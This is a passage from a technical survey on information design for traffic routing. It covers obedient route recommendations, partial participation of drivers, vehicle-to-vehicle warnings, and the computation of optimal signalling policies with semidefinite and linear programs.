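In Ambrogio and colleagues' example, three roads congest equally quickly, with $\alpha=1$, and have free-flow times

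$$\theta_1=c+h,\qquad\theta_2=c+wh,\qquad\theta_3=c.$$

The random number $h$ has an average of zero and could represent the weather. Road 3 is unaffected by it, and $w>0$ is the sensitivity of road 2 relative to road 1. If $w$ is strictly between 1 and 2, drivers sent to road 1 would rather take road 2. Here are the optimal flows for $c=2$ and $w=1.5$, when $h$ is $-0.4$ on fine days and $0.4$ on equally common stormy days:

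| | Share of drivers, fine day | Share of drivers, stormy day | Travel time, fine day | Travel time, stormy day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road 1 | 0.367 | 0.300 | 1.967 | 2.700 |
| Road 2 | 0.467 | 0.200 | 1.867 | 2.800 |
| Road 3 | 0.167 | 0.500 | 2.167 | 2.500 |

A driver sent to road 1 infers a 0.55 probability that the day is fine. This slightly improves the driver's estimate of road 1, but it improves the estimate of road 2 more, because road 2 gains more from fine weather. The driver expects a travel time of 2.297 on road 1 and 2.287 on road 2, so switching is slightly better.

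Checking the other pairs of roads shows that the planner can reach the optimum only if $w$ is exactly 1/2, 1 or 2. For other values, the drivers who want to switch are always those sent to the road of intermediate sensitivity. They prefer the most sensitive road if their recommendation suggests good weather, and the least sensitive road if it suggests bad weather. They stay only if the recommendation gives them no information about the weather, which happens when their road's sensitivity is exactly halfway between the other two, or when two of the roads are equally sensitive.

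More variable weather does not help the planner reach the optimum. With equal averages, the obedience condition depends only on covariances, and doubling every deviation from the average multiplies them all by four without changing their signs. Adding a dependable road can prevent the planner from reaching the optimum. Roads 1 and 2 have equal averages, so the planner could reach it if road 3 did not exist.

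Whether drivers obey the optimal recommendations also depends on how the roads' delays are correlated. Ambrogio, Cianfanelli and Como (2024), in *Information design for congestion minimization in transportation networks*, consider general covariances for three such roads. If road 3 is constant and road 2's free-flow time has twice the variance of road 1's, drivers sent to road 1 switch to road 2 only if the correlation between the two exceeds about 0.94. At a somewhat lower correlation, the optimum is obedient. They also show that negative correlation can prevent obedience. If road 1 is constant and the same event slows one of the other roads and speeds up the other, the optimum is obedient only if the two effects balance exactly.

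### A seven-link network with one uncertain link

In other layouts, the planner may fail to reach the optimum even if all routes have equal average free-flow times and no two links are correlated. Ambrogio and colleagues give an example with seven links, which form four routes:

- Route 1 uses links 1 and 5.
- Route 2 uses links 1, 3 and 6.
- Route 3 uses links 2, 4 and 6.
- Route 4 uses links 2 and 7.

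Only link 4 has an uncertain free-flow time. When link 4 is slower, the planner moves drivers off route 3, which frees space on link 6. This makes route 2 more attractive, so the planner sends more drivers there. Drivers on route 2 also use link 1, so the planner moves some drivers off route 1 to make room.

The optimal flow on route 1 therefore falls when route 3 gets slower, although one would expect it to rise. A driver sent along route 1 infers that link 4 is probably in good condition and so prefers route 3. Ambrogio and colleagues prove that, when averages are equal and links are uncorrelated, this cannot happen if the optimal flow on each route never falls when another route becomes slower. Parallel roads always meet this requirement.

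The example disproves a general claim, but the incentive to disobey in this network is too small for most drivers to notice. If every route has an average free-flow time of 5, and link 4's free-flow time is equally likely to be 0.1 above or below its average, a driver sent along route 1 would save about 0.001 by switching, on a trip of about 6.1.

The theorem does not cover networks where several splits of drivers among routes produce the same link flows, and Ambrogio and colleagues leave open how to find a split that drivers will obey. It is easy in some cases, such as when two pairs of parallel roads are joined end to end and the pairs' conditions are independent. The planner can then randomly choose each driver's road in each pair separately, and drivers will obey the optimal recommendations if each pair meets the two-road threshold.

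### Unequal travel times on the same day

The half-difference rule also means that drivers on the same trip can have quite different travel times. In the running example at $x=0.8$, the planner sends a quarter of drivers to road 1 on a fast day. Their trip takes 2.25, while the others' takes 1.75. Everyone's trip would have taken 2.0 if the planner had announced the state, so the recommendations make the trip 0.25 longer for drivers on road 1 and 0.25 shorter for the rest.

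Ambrogio and colleagues argue that this is not unfair, because all drivers on the same trip had the same chance of each recommendation. That is a reasonable defence if people drive often. If the planner draws each driver's road independently every day, then after 250 trips the standard deviation of drivers' average travel times due to luck in the draws is only about 0.012, or half a percent of the average trip. The inequality on the day matters more for someone making a single urgent trip.

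With affine latencies, this inequality is at most a factor of two. The travel time on a route in use at the optimum is $(\lambda+b_r)/2$, and $b_r$ lies between 0 and $\lambda$, so all drivers on the same trip take between $\lambda/2$ and $\lambda$. The optimum in Pigou's example reaches this limit, with trips of an hour and half an hour. *Average Unfairness in Routing Games* (Su, Alanqary and colleagues, 2026) describes the general limit, which is the largest possible ratio of marginal cost to travel time on a link. This ratio is 5 for latencies that rise with the fourth power of flow.

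Su and colleagues propose measuring unfairness by comparing the average travel time, rather than the longest, with the shortest. If the planner assigns routes at random, this measure shows how much longer a driver should expect to travel than those with the shortest trip. On the fast day in the running example, the longest trip takes 29% longer than the shortest, but the average trip takes only 7% longer. They prove that the average measure is always lower than the longest-trip measure unless all trips take equally long. A planner who limits the average measure can therefore get at least as close to the optimum as one who applies the same limit to the longest-trip measure.

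The random draw also helps make drivers obey. At $x=0.8$, the planner could produce the optimal flows by sending the same quarter of drivers to road 1 every day and varying only the others' routes, but that quarter would learn nothing from their recommendation. They would average 2.45 on road 1 and 2.35 if they always took road 2, so they would switch.

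## Recommendations that reach only some drivers

In the last two sections, every driver received a recommendation. In practice, some drivers use a different app or none at all, so the planner reaches only a share ν of them, called the participation rate. In some earlier examples, informing more drivers made traffic worse, but the signal in those examples did not change as more drivers received it. A planner who adjusts the policy to the participation rate can avoid this problem.

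### Two conditions that must hold together

In *Information Design in Non-atomic Routing Games with Partial Participation*, Zhu and Savla model participants and nonparticipants together. In state $\theta$, the planner sends an amount of traffic $\pi_r(\theta)$ along route $r$, and these amounts now add up to ν instead of 1. The other drivers get no message. They know the prior and the planner's policy but not the state, so the amount $y_r$ they put on route $r$ is the same in every state. The total traffic on the route is $\pi_r(\theta)+y_r$, and $c_r(\theta)$ is the resulting travel time.

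As before, participants obey if

$$\sum_\theta p(\theta)\,\pi_r(\theta)\,\big[c_r(\theta)-c_s(\theta)\big]\le0\quad\text{for all routes } r \text{ and } s,$$

and nonparticipants have no reason to switch if

$$y_r\sum_\theta p(\theta)\,\big[c_r(\theta)-c_s(\theta)\big]\le0\quad\text{for all routes } r \text{ and } s.$$

Drivers who receive no recommendation judge each route by its average travel time under the prior over states, so they use only routes for which that average is lowest.

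Each group's choices affect the travel times that the other group compares. If the planner keeps participants off a road, that road becomes faster on average and nonparticipants move onto it. Their move may then change which recommendations participants are willing to follow, so the planner has to solve for $\pi$ and $y$ together. But for any given policy, the nonparticipants' response is easy to find, because it minimises the expected value of Beckmann's potential with the participants' traffic held fixed.

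In the running example at $x=0.6$, the optimal flow on road 1 is 0.6 in the slow state and 0.3 in the fast state. A participation rate of 30% is not enough to achieve this, even though only 0.3 units of traffic have to change roads between states. The nonparticipants would have to put 0.3 units on road 1, but at the optimum road 1 takes 2.45 on average and road 2 takes 2.35, so they would all choose road 2.

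The planner must therefore fill road 1 with participants alone, which requires a participation rate of 60%. At that rate, the planner sends all participants to road 1 in the slow state and half of them in the fast state. Everyone obeys, and the social cost is 2.35, the optimum. Simply telling the same 60% of drivers the state would save nothing.

The assumption that people know the policy of an app they do not use is strong, although they need only the average travel times, which they could learn from experience. Zhu and Savla also mention a variant in which nonparticipants do not know the policy and consider every split of the participants equally likely. In *Convergence in a Repeated Non-atomic Routing Game with Partial Signaling* (2022), nonparticipants instead respond to a forecast of the participants' traffic.

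### Why more participants never raise the lowest achievable cost

Zhu and Savla prove that, on parallel roads, the social cost of the best policy with one split per state never rises as ν increases. The main idea of the proof is that a planner who gains participants can recommend the routes they were already using.

Suppose the planner has an obedient policy $\pi$ and a fraction $k$ of the nonparticipants on each route now joins. The planner adds them to the traffic that the old policy sends along that route:

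$$\pi'_r(\theta)=\pi_r(\theta)+k\,y_r,\qquad y'_r=(1-k)\,y_r.$$

The total traffic on each route is the same as before in every state, so travel times and the social cost do not change. The remaining nonparticipants still have no reason to switch. For participants, the left-hand side of the obedience condition becomes

$$\sum_\theta p(\theta)\,\pi_r(\theta)\,\big[c_r(\theta)-c_s(\theta)\big]+k\,y_r\sum_\theta p(\theta)\,\big[c_r(\theta)-c_s(\theta)\big].$$

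The first sum is at most zero because participants obeyed the old policy. The second term is at most zero because nonparticipants were content with their routes. The new policy is therefore obedient and costs the same as the old one, so the best policy at the higher participation rate costs no more.

All participants can draw their recommendations from the same pool, so the planner does not have to identify the newcomers or know which routes they used to take. A driver told to take route $r$ can't tell whether the recommendation belongs to the original policy or to the added traffic, but route $r$ is a best choice either way.

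The proof in the paper's Appendix F uses the same construction, but applies it over small intervals of ν and assumes that some optimal policy changes continuously with ν. This assumption fails in the paper's two-road example, where the optimal policy jumps at about ν = 0.19. The theorem is still correct, because the construction works for an increase in ν of any size. It also works on other networks and for policies with several splits per state, since the planner can add $k\,y_r$ to every split.

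The planner needs to know the participation rate, because the social cost can rise if more drivers join and the planner keeps recommending routes in the old proportions.

### A two-road example with five units of traffic

Zhu and Savla illustrate the theorem with five units of traffic and two roads, whose travel times are:

| | Probability | Road 1 | Road 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.6 | $5+4f_1$ | $25+2f_2$ |
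| State 2 | 0.4 | $20+f_1$ | $15+2f_2$ |

Without information, drivers put 4.17 units on road 1. Both roads take 22.67 on average, so the expected total travel time is 113.33. If everyone knows the state, all drivers take road 1 in state 1 but only 1.67 units take it in state 2, and the expected total rises to 118.33.

The optimum puts 3.33 units on road 1 in state 1 and 2.5 in state 2, for an expected total of 107.5. The paper gives the minimum as 83.33, which does not match its own parameters. That number is the lowest expected value of Beckmann's potential, so the paper probably reports the minimum of the wrong function.

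The table compares three kinds of policy at different participation rates. The costs follow from the latencies above and, where ν is 0.25 or more, from the best public signals in the paper's numerical results.

| ν | Full information to participants | Best public signal to participants | Best private recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 113.33 | 113.33 | 113.33 |
| 1/6 | 112.71 | 112.71 | 112.71 |
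| 0.25 | 112.86 | 112.86 | 111.32 |
| 0.5 | 115.21 | 113.33 | 109.65 |
| 1 | 118.33 | 113.33 | 109.65 |

When at most 1/6 of drivers participate, the planner can do no better than tell participants the state. At 1/6, participants average 20.67 per trip and nonparticipants average 22.92, which is slightly worse than if nobody had been informed.

A few more participants bring no further benefit. Once ν reaches about 0.19, the planner has enough participants to use a different kind of policy, in which all nonparticipants take road 1 and only participants take road 2. The total then falls until ν reaches about 0.43. At that point the planner can put 2.13 units on road 2 in state 2, the most the best policy ever needs there.

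At ν = 0.5, the 2.5 units of participants split as follows:

| | Participants on road 1 | Participants on road 2 | Time on road 1 | Time on road 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1.58 | 0.92 | 21.30 | 26.85 |
| State 2 | 0.37 | 2.13 | 22.87 | 19.26 |

The planner would like to send more drivers to road 2 in state 1, but drivers sent there would then stop obeying. A driver sent to road 2 already thinks state 2 has a probability of only 0.61 and expects a trip of 22.25 on either road. Participants would therefore do just as well on average by always taking road 1, which is what nonparticipants do. Both groups average 21.93, compared with 22.67 when nobody has information.

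This arrangement is fair, but it gives drivers no private reason to take part. The planner has used the participants' entire information advantage to improve traffic for everyone. If using the app took any effort, drivers would prefer to let others use it.

### Why public signals can do worse with a larger audience

The total travel time under the best public signal falls to 112.71 at ν = 1/6, but rises back to 113.33 as more drivers receive it. At ν = 0.25, Zhu and Savla find that full information is the best public signal. At ν = 0.5 and above, the best public signal gives no information.

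The construction behind the monotonicity theorem does not work for public signals. Everyone sees the same message, so when the audience grows, the planner can't give new recipients an uninformative message while existing ones continue to learn the state. Too many drivers then respond to the message. Private recommendations are at least as good as public signals at every participation rate.

Zhu and Savla report similar results for two roads that follow the US Bureau of Public Roads formula, and for a Braess-shaped network with affine or quadratic latencies. On the Braess-shaped network, full information was the best public signal at every participation rate. The results for the Bureau of Public Roads formula deserve some caution, because the printed flows do not fit the printed parameters. For example, after one public message all five units choose road 1. In state 1, the travel time would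 then be about 34 on that road and 25 on the empty road 2.

### Keeping traffic off one road

A city may care more about keeping through traffic out of residential streets than about total travel time. *Information Design for Regulating Traffic Flows under Uncertain Network State* (Wu and Amin, 2019) responds to complaints that navigation apps fill such streets with cars. In its model, an authority sends a noisy signal about accidents to a fixed share of drivers, and all recipients see the same signal. The authority wants to minimise the average spillover, meaning the traffic on one route above a chosen limit.

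In their example, ten units of traffic choose between two routes. Route 1 takes $15+f_1$ normally and $15+3f_1$ after an accident, which happens with probability 0.3. Route 2 always takes $20+2f_2$, and the authority wants at most 2.5 units on it.

Without information, 3.06 units take route 2 every day, so the average spillover is 0.56. If all drivers know about accidents, 5 units take route 2 on accident days and 1.67 on other days, for an average spillover of 0.75. If at least a quarter of drivers receive the signal, the best policy is to warn them after 53% of accidents and never at other times:

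- **Without a warning**, recipients think an accident has a probability of 1/6. This is just low enough to keep traffic on route 2 down to the limit of 2.5 units.
- **After a warning**, recipients know there has been an accident, and 5 units take route 2. Warnings go out on 16% of days, so the average spillover is $0.16\times2.5=0.4$.

The spillover is 47% lower than with full information and 28% lower than with no information (the paper's figure is 18%, but its parameters imply 28%). If accidents happened on fewer than a sixth of days, the authority could keep route 2 within the limit by giving drivers no information.

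The authority can achieve the same spillover of 0.4 by sending recommendations to only 13.3% of drivers. At that share it should report every accident, because there are too few recipients to overcrowd route 2. Between 13.3% and 25%, it should report a smaller fraction of accidents as the share grows. Above 25%, the best signal no longer changes.

Sending the signal to more drivers never raises the minimum spillover, but it can raise travel times, which the authority is not trying to minimise. The average travel time is 26.11 without information, 25.57 when 13.3% of drivers receive the best signal, and 25.80 when 25% or more receive it.

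An authority that could limit access would therefore choose 13.3%, where it can also be fully truthful. Recipients would average 24.05 and everyone else 25.80, a difference of 7%. If drivers can join freely, they keep joining until the share reaches 25% and this advantage disappears. The authority in Wu and Amin's model thus has to choose between restricting access to accurate information and offering everyone a less accurate signal.

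### Cars that warn one another of hazards

Partial participation also matters when drivers respond to a warning by slowing down instead of changing routes. *On Partial Adoption of Vehicle-to-Vehicle Communication* (Gould and Brown, 2022) studies cars that detect accidents and broadcast warnings to other cars with the same equipment. Each driver chooses whether to drive carefully or recklessly. The penalty is 1 for driving carefully when there is no accident, which wastes time, and $r>1$ for driving recklessly when there is one, which risks running into it. The other two outcomes carry no penalty.

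If a driver thinks an accident has probability $P$, careful driving has an expected cost of $1-P$ and reckless driving $rP$. The driver therefore prefers to drive recklessly when $P$ is below $1/(1+r)$. The probability of an accident rises with the share of drivers who are reckless.

In one example, $r=3$ and the accident probability is 0.1 plus 0.3 times the reckless share. Without warnings, half of drivers are reckless and the accident probability settles at 25%, where drivers are indifferent between reckless and careful driving. Now suppose that 90% of cars have the equipment, which detects 81% of accidents and displays every warning. An equipped driver who sees no warning thinks the probability of an accident is only about 8%, and so drives recklessly. The overall accident probability rises to about 30%, even though warned drivers and those without the equipment are all careful. If the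 equipment displays only 43% of warnings, the overall probability is about 34%.

Gould and Brown prove that the accident probability is always lowest when the equipment displays either every warning or none. They obtain the same result in a later version that allows false alarms, *Information Design for Vehicle-to-Vehicle Communication* (2023).

Reducing accidents can conflict with reducing drivers' costs. In the example, displaying every warning raises the accident probability from 25% to 30%, but lowers the average cost per driver from 0.75 to about 0.23 because most drivers can now go fast when the road is clear and slow down when it is not. This may not be an improvement overall, since the model's costs leave out the harm that accidents do to anyone other than these drivers.

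*Adverse Effects of V2V Adoption on Road Safety* (Liu, Brown and Paarporn, 2026) corrects an error in this model. The original version calculates the accident probability from the average reckless share over times with and without warnings. The corrected version calculates a probability for each case and then averages the probabilities. The two methods agree when the accident probability is linear in the reckless share, so the correction does not affect the example above.

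Using the corrected model, Liu, Brown and Paarporn show that wider adoption can cause more accidents if the display rate stays fixed. In their example, the accident probability is 23.0% when no cars have the equipment. When all cars have it, the probability is 23.5% if the equipment displays 35% of the accidents it detects, and 21.2% if it displays all of them.

They also prove that if the designer chooses the best display rate for each level of adoption, the accident probability never rises with adoption. This resembles the theorem for route recommendations but holds for a different reason. With no warnings, adoption does not affect accidents. Displaying every warning is better than displaying none only when accidents become so unlikely that all unwarned drivers, equipped or not, are reckless. In that case warnings cannot make anyone more reckless, and each additional equipped car adds a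 driver who slows down when warned.

Liu, Brown and Paarporn also show that warnings can reduce accidents only if $r$ is less than $(1-p_0)/p_1$, where $p_0$ is the accident probability when everyone is careful and $p_1$ is the probability when everyone is reckless. In Gould and Brown's example, this limit is $0.9/0.4=2.25$ and $r$ is 3, so warnings could not reduce accidents even if every car had the equipment and it detected every accident.

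## Computing the best recommendation policy

In the running example, two numbers described a policy, and simple geometry was enough to find the best one. In general, a policy specifies a probability distribution over traffic splits for each state. Traffic can split in infinitely many ways, so a computer cannot try every distribution.

One option is to allow only a fixed, finite set of splits. The cost and the left-hand side of each obedience inequality are then sums of the policy's probabilities, each multiplied by a known number, so the planner can find the best probabilities with a linear program. Hu and Ferguson (2026), in *Robust Information Design with Heterogeneous Beliefs in Bayesian Congestion Games*, prove that some finite set is always enough on parallel roads with affine latencies, because any policy can be replaced by one that uses finitely many splits, has the same cost and gives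 drivers the same incentives. But the planner does not know in advance which splits to include, and a grid with steps of 1% has 101 splits for two roads and about 4.6 million for five.

### Replacing a distribution with its moments

With affine latencies, the planner needs to know only a few averages of the distribution. Suppose road $r$ takes $a_rz_r+b_r$ when a share $z_r$ of drivers uses it, where $a_r$ and $b_r$ depend on the state. Within each state, let $m_r$ be the average of $z_r$ and let $Q_{rs}$ be the average of the product $z_rz_s$. These are the first and second moments of the split. If everyone receives a recommendation, the social cost is

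$$\sum_\theta p(\theta)\sum_r\big[a_rQ_{rr}+b_rm_r\big],$$

and the obedience condition is

$$\sum_\theta p(\theta)\big[a_rQ_{rr}-a_sQ_{rs}+(b_r-b_s)\,m_r\big]\le0\quad\text{for all roads } r \text{ and } s.$$

Two policies with the same moments therefore have the same cost, and either both are obedient or neither is. With five roads and two states, the planner chooses 40 numbers instead of two distributions. The same approach works when routes share links, although more entries of $Q$ then appear in each formula. If latencies are polynomials of degree $D$, the formulas involve moments up to degree $D+1$, because they multiply a travel time by a share of drivers.

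The remaining difficulty is that some lists of numbers are not the moments of any random share. For example, a random share cannot have an average of 0.5 and an average square of 0.2, because its variance would be negative.

### Why two roads need only one split per state

The earlier averaging argument showed that randomising between splits never helps on two roads with affine latencies. In terms of moments, the variance condition gives the same result. Take the running example at $x=0.4$. Let $m$ and $q$ be the average and the average square of the share on road 1, with subscripts for the slow and fast states. The social cost is

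$$2.8+q_{\text{slow}}+q_{\text{fast}}-1.1\,m_{\text{slow}}-0.7\,m_{\text{fast}},$$

and drivers sent to road 1 obey if

$$q_{\text{slow}}+q_{\text{fast}}-0.6\,m_{\text{slow}}-0.2\,m_{\text{fast}}\le0.$$

The condition for road 2 also contains $q_{\text{slow}}+q_{\text{fast}}$ with a plus sign. Reducing either $q$ therefore lowers the cost and makes drivers more willing to obey. For a given average $m$, the smallest possible $q$ is $m^2$, which the planner reaches by using the same split every time the state occurs. Minimising the cost over these single splits gives the policy that the geometric method found.

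In *Information Design in Non-atomic Routing Games with Partial Participation*, Zhu and Savla prove that one split per state is still enough when some drivers receive no recommendation, because averaging the splits gives those drivers no reason to switch. The result also holds for quadratic latencies if, in each state, the squared term has the same coefficient on both roads, because the cubic terms in the obedience condition then cancel.

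With three or more roads, the term $-a_sQ_{rs}$ can make randomising useful. If roads $r$ and $s$ tend to be busy at the same time, a driver sent to road $r$ expects road $s$ to be crowded too, so has less reason to switch to it. Replacing the random splits with their average would remove this effect.

### Semidefinite programs and lower bounds

For more than two roads, the variance condition has a matrix version. Put the number 1 and the shares in a list $v=(1,z_1,\dots,z_n)$, and let $M$ be the matrix of the average products of its entries. For any list of weights $u$,

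$$u^{\mathsf T}Mu=E\big[(u\cdot v)^2\big]\ge0.$$

A symmetric matrix with this property is called positive semidefinite. A semidefinite program minimises a linear function of a matrix's entries, subject to linear constraints and the requirement that the matrix be positive semidefinite. Standard software solves such programs efficiently if they are not too large.

The planner can minimise the cost over all positive semidefinite matrices that satisfy the obedience inequalities, have no negative entries and are consistent with shares that add up to 1. This problem is a relaxation because the conditions hold for the moments of every obedient policy but also for some matrices that do not come from any policy. The minimum is therefore a lower bound on the cost of any obedient policy.

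*Fragmented Obedient Equilibria in Routing Games* (Wang and Anastasopoulos, 2026) shows that these conditions exactly describe the possible moments when there are at most four routes. The paper's model has no random state, but the result carries over to one when everyone participates, because each state has its own matrix and only linear constraints connect the matrices.

With five routes, the relaxation can admit moments that no policy can produce. Arrange the routes in a ring, and suppose that no split uses two non-neighbouring routes, so each split uses either one route or two neighbours. The product of two shares is never more than half the sum of their squares, so if the moments are the same all round the ring, the average product for neighbours is at most 0.5 times the average square. The semidefinite conditions allow the average product to be up to 0.618 times the average square.

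### Closing the gap from both sides

A lower bound does not provide a policy, so Zhu and Savla combine it with a search for one. Their method also handles nonparticipants, whose traffic is an additional unknown:

1. **Write the problem in moments.** If the nonparticipants' traffic is known, the cost and all the constraints are linear in the moments. If it is not, the planner allows a certain number of splits and treats the splits, their probabilities and the nonparticipants' traffic as unknowns. The cost and constraints are then polynomials in these unknowns.
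2. **Relax it.** The program GloptiPoly replaces each product of unknowns with a new variable and requires the matrix of these variables to be positive semidefinite. Higher levels of the relaxation include products of more unknowns, which takes longer but gives a tighter lower bound.
3. **Find a policy.** MATLAB's MultiStart function runs a local search from many starting points. Each search keeps making small improvements until it finds no more, and the planner keeps the cheapest obedient policy. Its cost is an upper bound on the cost of the best policy.
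4. **Compare the two bounds.** If they agree, no policy with the chosen number of splits is better. If they differ, the gap is the most that the planner could still save with that number of splits.

The local search needs this check because it can stop at a policy that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. In the earlier example with five units of traffic, two very different kinds of policy have almost the same cost near ν = 0.19, so a search could easily stop at the worse one. With 100 starting points and the third level of the relaxation, Zhu and Savla found a negligible gap in all their two-road and Braess-shaped examples.

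They also state that the first level is exact for any two roads with affine latencies. That is true when everyone participates. But the proof for partial participation relies on a matrix being positive semidefinite when it is not, and the result fails in their five-unit example. At ν = 0.185, the best policy costs 112.71, but the first level gives a bound of at most 112.50.

The first level of the relaxation gives too low a cost here because it allows a random mixture of two traffic patterns. In one, all participants always take road 2 and everyone else takes road 1. Its cost is only 112.46, but participants would not obey the recommendations. They would obey in the other pattern, and mixing in enough of it satisfies the obedience condition on average. The mixture is impossible in practice because nonparticipants would have to change roads according to a random draw they cannot see. The error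 is only about 0.2%, and higher levels of the relaxation can reduce it.

### How many splits the planner needs

The comparison covers only policies with the chosen number of splits, so the planner needs to know how many are enough. For $s$ states, $n$ routes and latencies of degree $D$, Zhu and Savla prove that some optimal policy uses at most

$$s\binom{D+n}{D+1}$$

splits. The shares add up to 1, so $n-1$ of them determine a split. A polynomial of degree $D+1$ in $n-1$ variables has $\binom{D+n}{D+1}$ terms, including the constant, and the policy matters only through the averages of these terms. By Carathéodory's theorem, any average of points in a space with $k$ dimensions is also an average of at most $k+1$ of those points. The planner can therefore reproduce all the relevant moments in each state with the stated number of splits.

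If everyone participates, a standard fact about linear programs often gives a smaller bound on the number of splits needed. For a finite menu that includes every split used by some optimal policy, the linear program for the probabilities has an optimal solution with no more positive probabilities than constraints. There are $s$ constraints that make probabilities add up to 1 and $n(n-1)$ obedience constraints, so $s+n(n-1)$ splits are enough, whatever the degree of the latencies. The table shows both bounds for two states.

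| Routes | Zhu and Savla's bound, affine latencies | Zhu and Savla's bound, degree 4 | Linear-programming bound, any degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 4 |
| 3 | 12 | 42 | 8 |
| 5 | 30 | 252 | 22 |
| 10 | 110 | 4,004 | 92 |

In simulations, far fewer splits sufficed. Zhu and Savla tried two, three and four splits for two roads and two states, using the degree-4 Bureau of Public Roads formula, and found the same cost each time. This suggests, but does not prove, that two splits are enough, one for each state. They leave open whether policies with one split per state are always close to optimal.

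### Larger networks

Zhu and Savla also timed their method on networks of up to five parallel roads with affine latencies and two states. The runtime grew roughly exponentially with the number of roads, even though they used only two starting points for the local search. Their theoretical estimate of the runtime grows more slowly when the level of the relaxation is fixed. They think the way the computing facility managed its resources may explain part of the difference. A test with so few roads cannot establish the long-run growth rate.

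The practical problem is that, on a general network, the method's size depends on the number of routes rather than links. A grid of ten by ten blocks has 184,756 shortest routes between opposite corners.

Wang and Anastasopoulos suggest considering at most four routes, even on a large network. Their semidefinite program is then exact, and the planner can recover a policy with at most ten splits per state. The four-route limit seems realistic for a navigation app that offers a few alternatives. But the program then guarantees only that drivers won't prefer another of the listed routes. A driver who knows a faster back road may still disobey.

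Machine learning avoids listing every possible policy, but it may not solve the same problem. *Reinforcement Learning-based Sequential Route Recommendation for System-Optimal Traffic Assignment* (2025) trains a single program to recommend routes to drivers one after another, aiming for the social optimum. It guides the training with the method of successive averages, a traditional way to compute how traffic divides among routes. In tests on the Braess network and a textbook network, training was faster and gave better results when the program could choose only from routes selected using the social optimum.

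That approach assigns drivers in sequence, which is useful when they set off at different times. However, the social optimum has no obedience condition, so drivers may gain by ignoring the recommendations. A learning method for information design would also have to estimate that gain and penalise any policy under which it is positive.

### Finite numbers of drivers

With finitely many drivers, the planner chooses a probability for each complete assignment of drivers to roads. Twenty drivers and three roads give about 3.5 billion assignments. Tracking only the number of drivers on each road leaves 231 possibilities, but it omits which driver takes which road, and that matters if some drivers can use only certain roads.

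Zhou, Nguyen and Xu (2021), in *Algorithmic Information Design in Multi-Player Games*, study this problem when each driver uses a single road. For each state, their linear program has variables for the joint probability that a given driver is sent to a given road and that the roads carry given numbers of drivers. These probabilities are enough to calculate costs and check obedience. To make recommendations, the planner first draws the number of drivers on each road. Given those numbers, the probabilities of sending each driver to each road form a fractional assignment, which a network-flow algorithm converts into a random choice among assignments that give each driver one road.

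The method finds the best private policy in time polynomial in $N^R$, where $N$ is the number of drivers and $R$ the number of roads, so it is practical only for a few roads. Zhou and colleagues conjecture that the problem is NP-hard when there are many roads, even with only one state and no restrictions on which roads drivers can use. For private policies, they prove NP-hardness only for the subproblem of finding a violated constraint in the dual linear program (a companion program with the same optimal value). For public signals, they prove that it is NP-hard to get very close to the best policy.

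When the network has only one possible state, the problem is much simpler with a continuum of drivers, because the planner only has to find a Wardrop equilibrium by minimising a convex potential. With finitely many drivers, a recommendation can be obedient even if the other road currently looks faster, because switching adds to the congestion there. There may therefore be several equilibria, and randomising among assignments may help.

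With a continuum of drivers, the planner also does not need to round shares to whole drivers. If all drivers have the same routes available, the planner does not need to track who takes which route, because the drivers are interchangeable.

### Drivers who commit before seeing the recommendation

The problem also becomes easier if drivers decide whether to follow the app before they see its recommendation. Each driver then compares the average travel time under the policy with the average on their best fixed route. Castiglioni, Marchesi and colleagues (2020), in *Signaling in Bayesian Network Congestion Games*, argue that this describes people who choose whether to adopt a navigation app, and that reputation or a contract could make them keep to their decision. Without such a commitment, a driver who dislikes the recommendation can take another road.

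With two roads, drivers will commit to a policy in advance under the same condition that makes them obey each recommendation. With three or more roads, the condition for committing is weaker. In the earlier example of three roads affected by the same weather, the planner could not reach the social optimum because drivers sent to road 1 preferred road 2. But drivers who had to commit in advance would accept the optimal policy, because the average trip under it takes 2.287, while each road takes 2.333 on average.

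Castiglioni and colleagues show how to find the best policy under this condition for finitely many drivers who share an origin and destination, on any network with affine latencies:

1. They write a linear program with a variable for every state and every complete assignment of drivers. It has far too many variables to list, but relatively few constraints, because each driver's expected time has to be compared only with the shortest expected route.
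2. They take the dual, which has few variables and a very large number of constraints.
3. They solve the dual with the ellipsoid method, which does not need a list of the constraints as long as another algorithm can find one that a proposed solution violates.
4. To find a violated constraint, they solve a minimum-cost flow problem, which looks for the cheapest way to send a given number of drivers through a network. They replace each link with parallel copies that hold one driver each and become increasingly expensive.

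The total time is polynomial in the size of the network and the number of drivers. The fourth step depends on both assumptions. Because the drivers are interchangeable, only the number of drivers on each link matters, and because the latencies are affine, each copy's cost is at least as high as that of the one before.

If drivers do not all have the same routes available, finding the best policy is NP-hard, even with affine latencies, a single known state and routes that each consist of one road. Castiglioni and colleagues prove this by encoding a standard logic problem as a congestion game in which a policy with low enough total travel time exists only if the logic problem has a solution.

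For a continuum of drivers with a common origin and destination, commitment makes the planner's problem much simpler. With total traffic of 1, drivers accept the policy if

$$E[C(f)]\le E[c_s(f)]\quad\text{for every route } s.$$

With affine latencies, $C$ is convex in the link flows and $c_s$ is linear, so the planner minimises a convex function over a convex set. The planner then needs only one flow per state on any network and can check all routes at once with a shortest-path calculation.

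This simplification does not extend to drivers with different origins or destinations. Each group's total travel time then includes products of its own traffic and other groups' traffic, and these products are not convex. The NP-hardness proof does not show how hard this case is, because it relies on drivers who cannot be divided among roads.

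## The price of anarchy with no, full and designed information

When drivers know the state, selfish routing on a network with affine latencies leads to a total travel time of at most 4/3 of the optimum. When the state is random, the equilibrium depends on what drivers are told, so each information policy has its own price of anarchy. This ratio also depends on whether the planner who sets the optimum knows the state.

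### Choosing the benchmark

The usual benchmark is the social optimum, which uses the best flow for each state. An alternative is the best single flow for all states, chosen by a planner who cannot see the state either. In the running example at $x=0.8$, this planner would put 0.45 units on road 1 every day, for a social cost of 2.395, compared with 2.315 at the social optimum. Drivers without information have a social cost of 2.4, which is 0.2% above the planner's and 3.7% above the social optimum.

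When latencies are affine and drivers don't know the network's state, the expected total latency at equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the lowest that a planner who also doesn't know the state could achieve. *Information Signalling with Concurrent Monetary Incentives in Bayesian Congestion Games* (Ferguson, Brown and Marden, 2024) shows that the expected total latency of any flow that is the same in every state equals its total latency when each link has its average latency function, and that uninformed drivers respond to those same averages. The average of affine functions is also affine, so the usual 4/3 bound applies.

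This benchmark leaves out the cost of failing to adapt to the state, which is much of the cost that information design is meant to reduce. Good recommendations can even achieve a lower cost than the benchmark, as they do in the running example at $x=0.8$. The bounds below therefore use the social optimum.

### Full information keeps the bound

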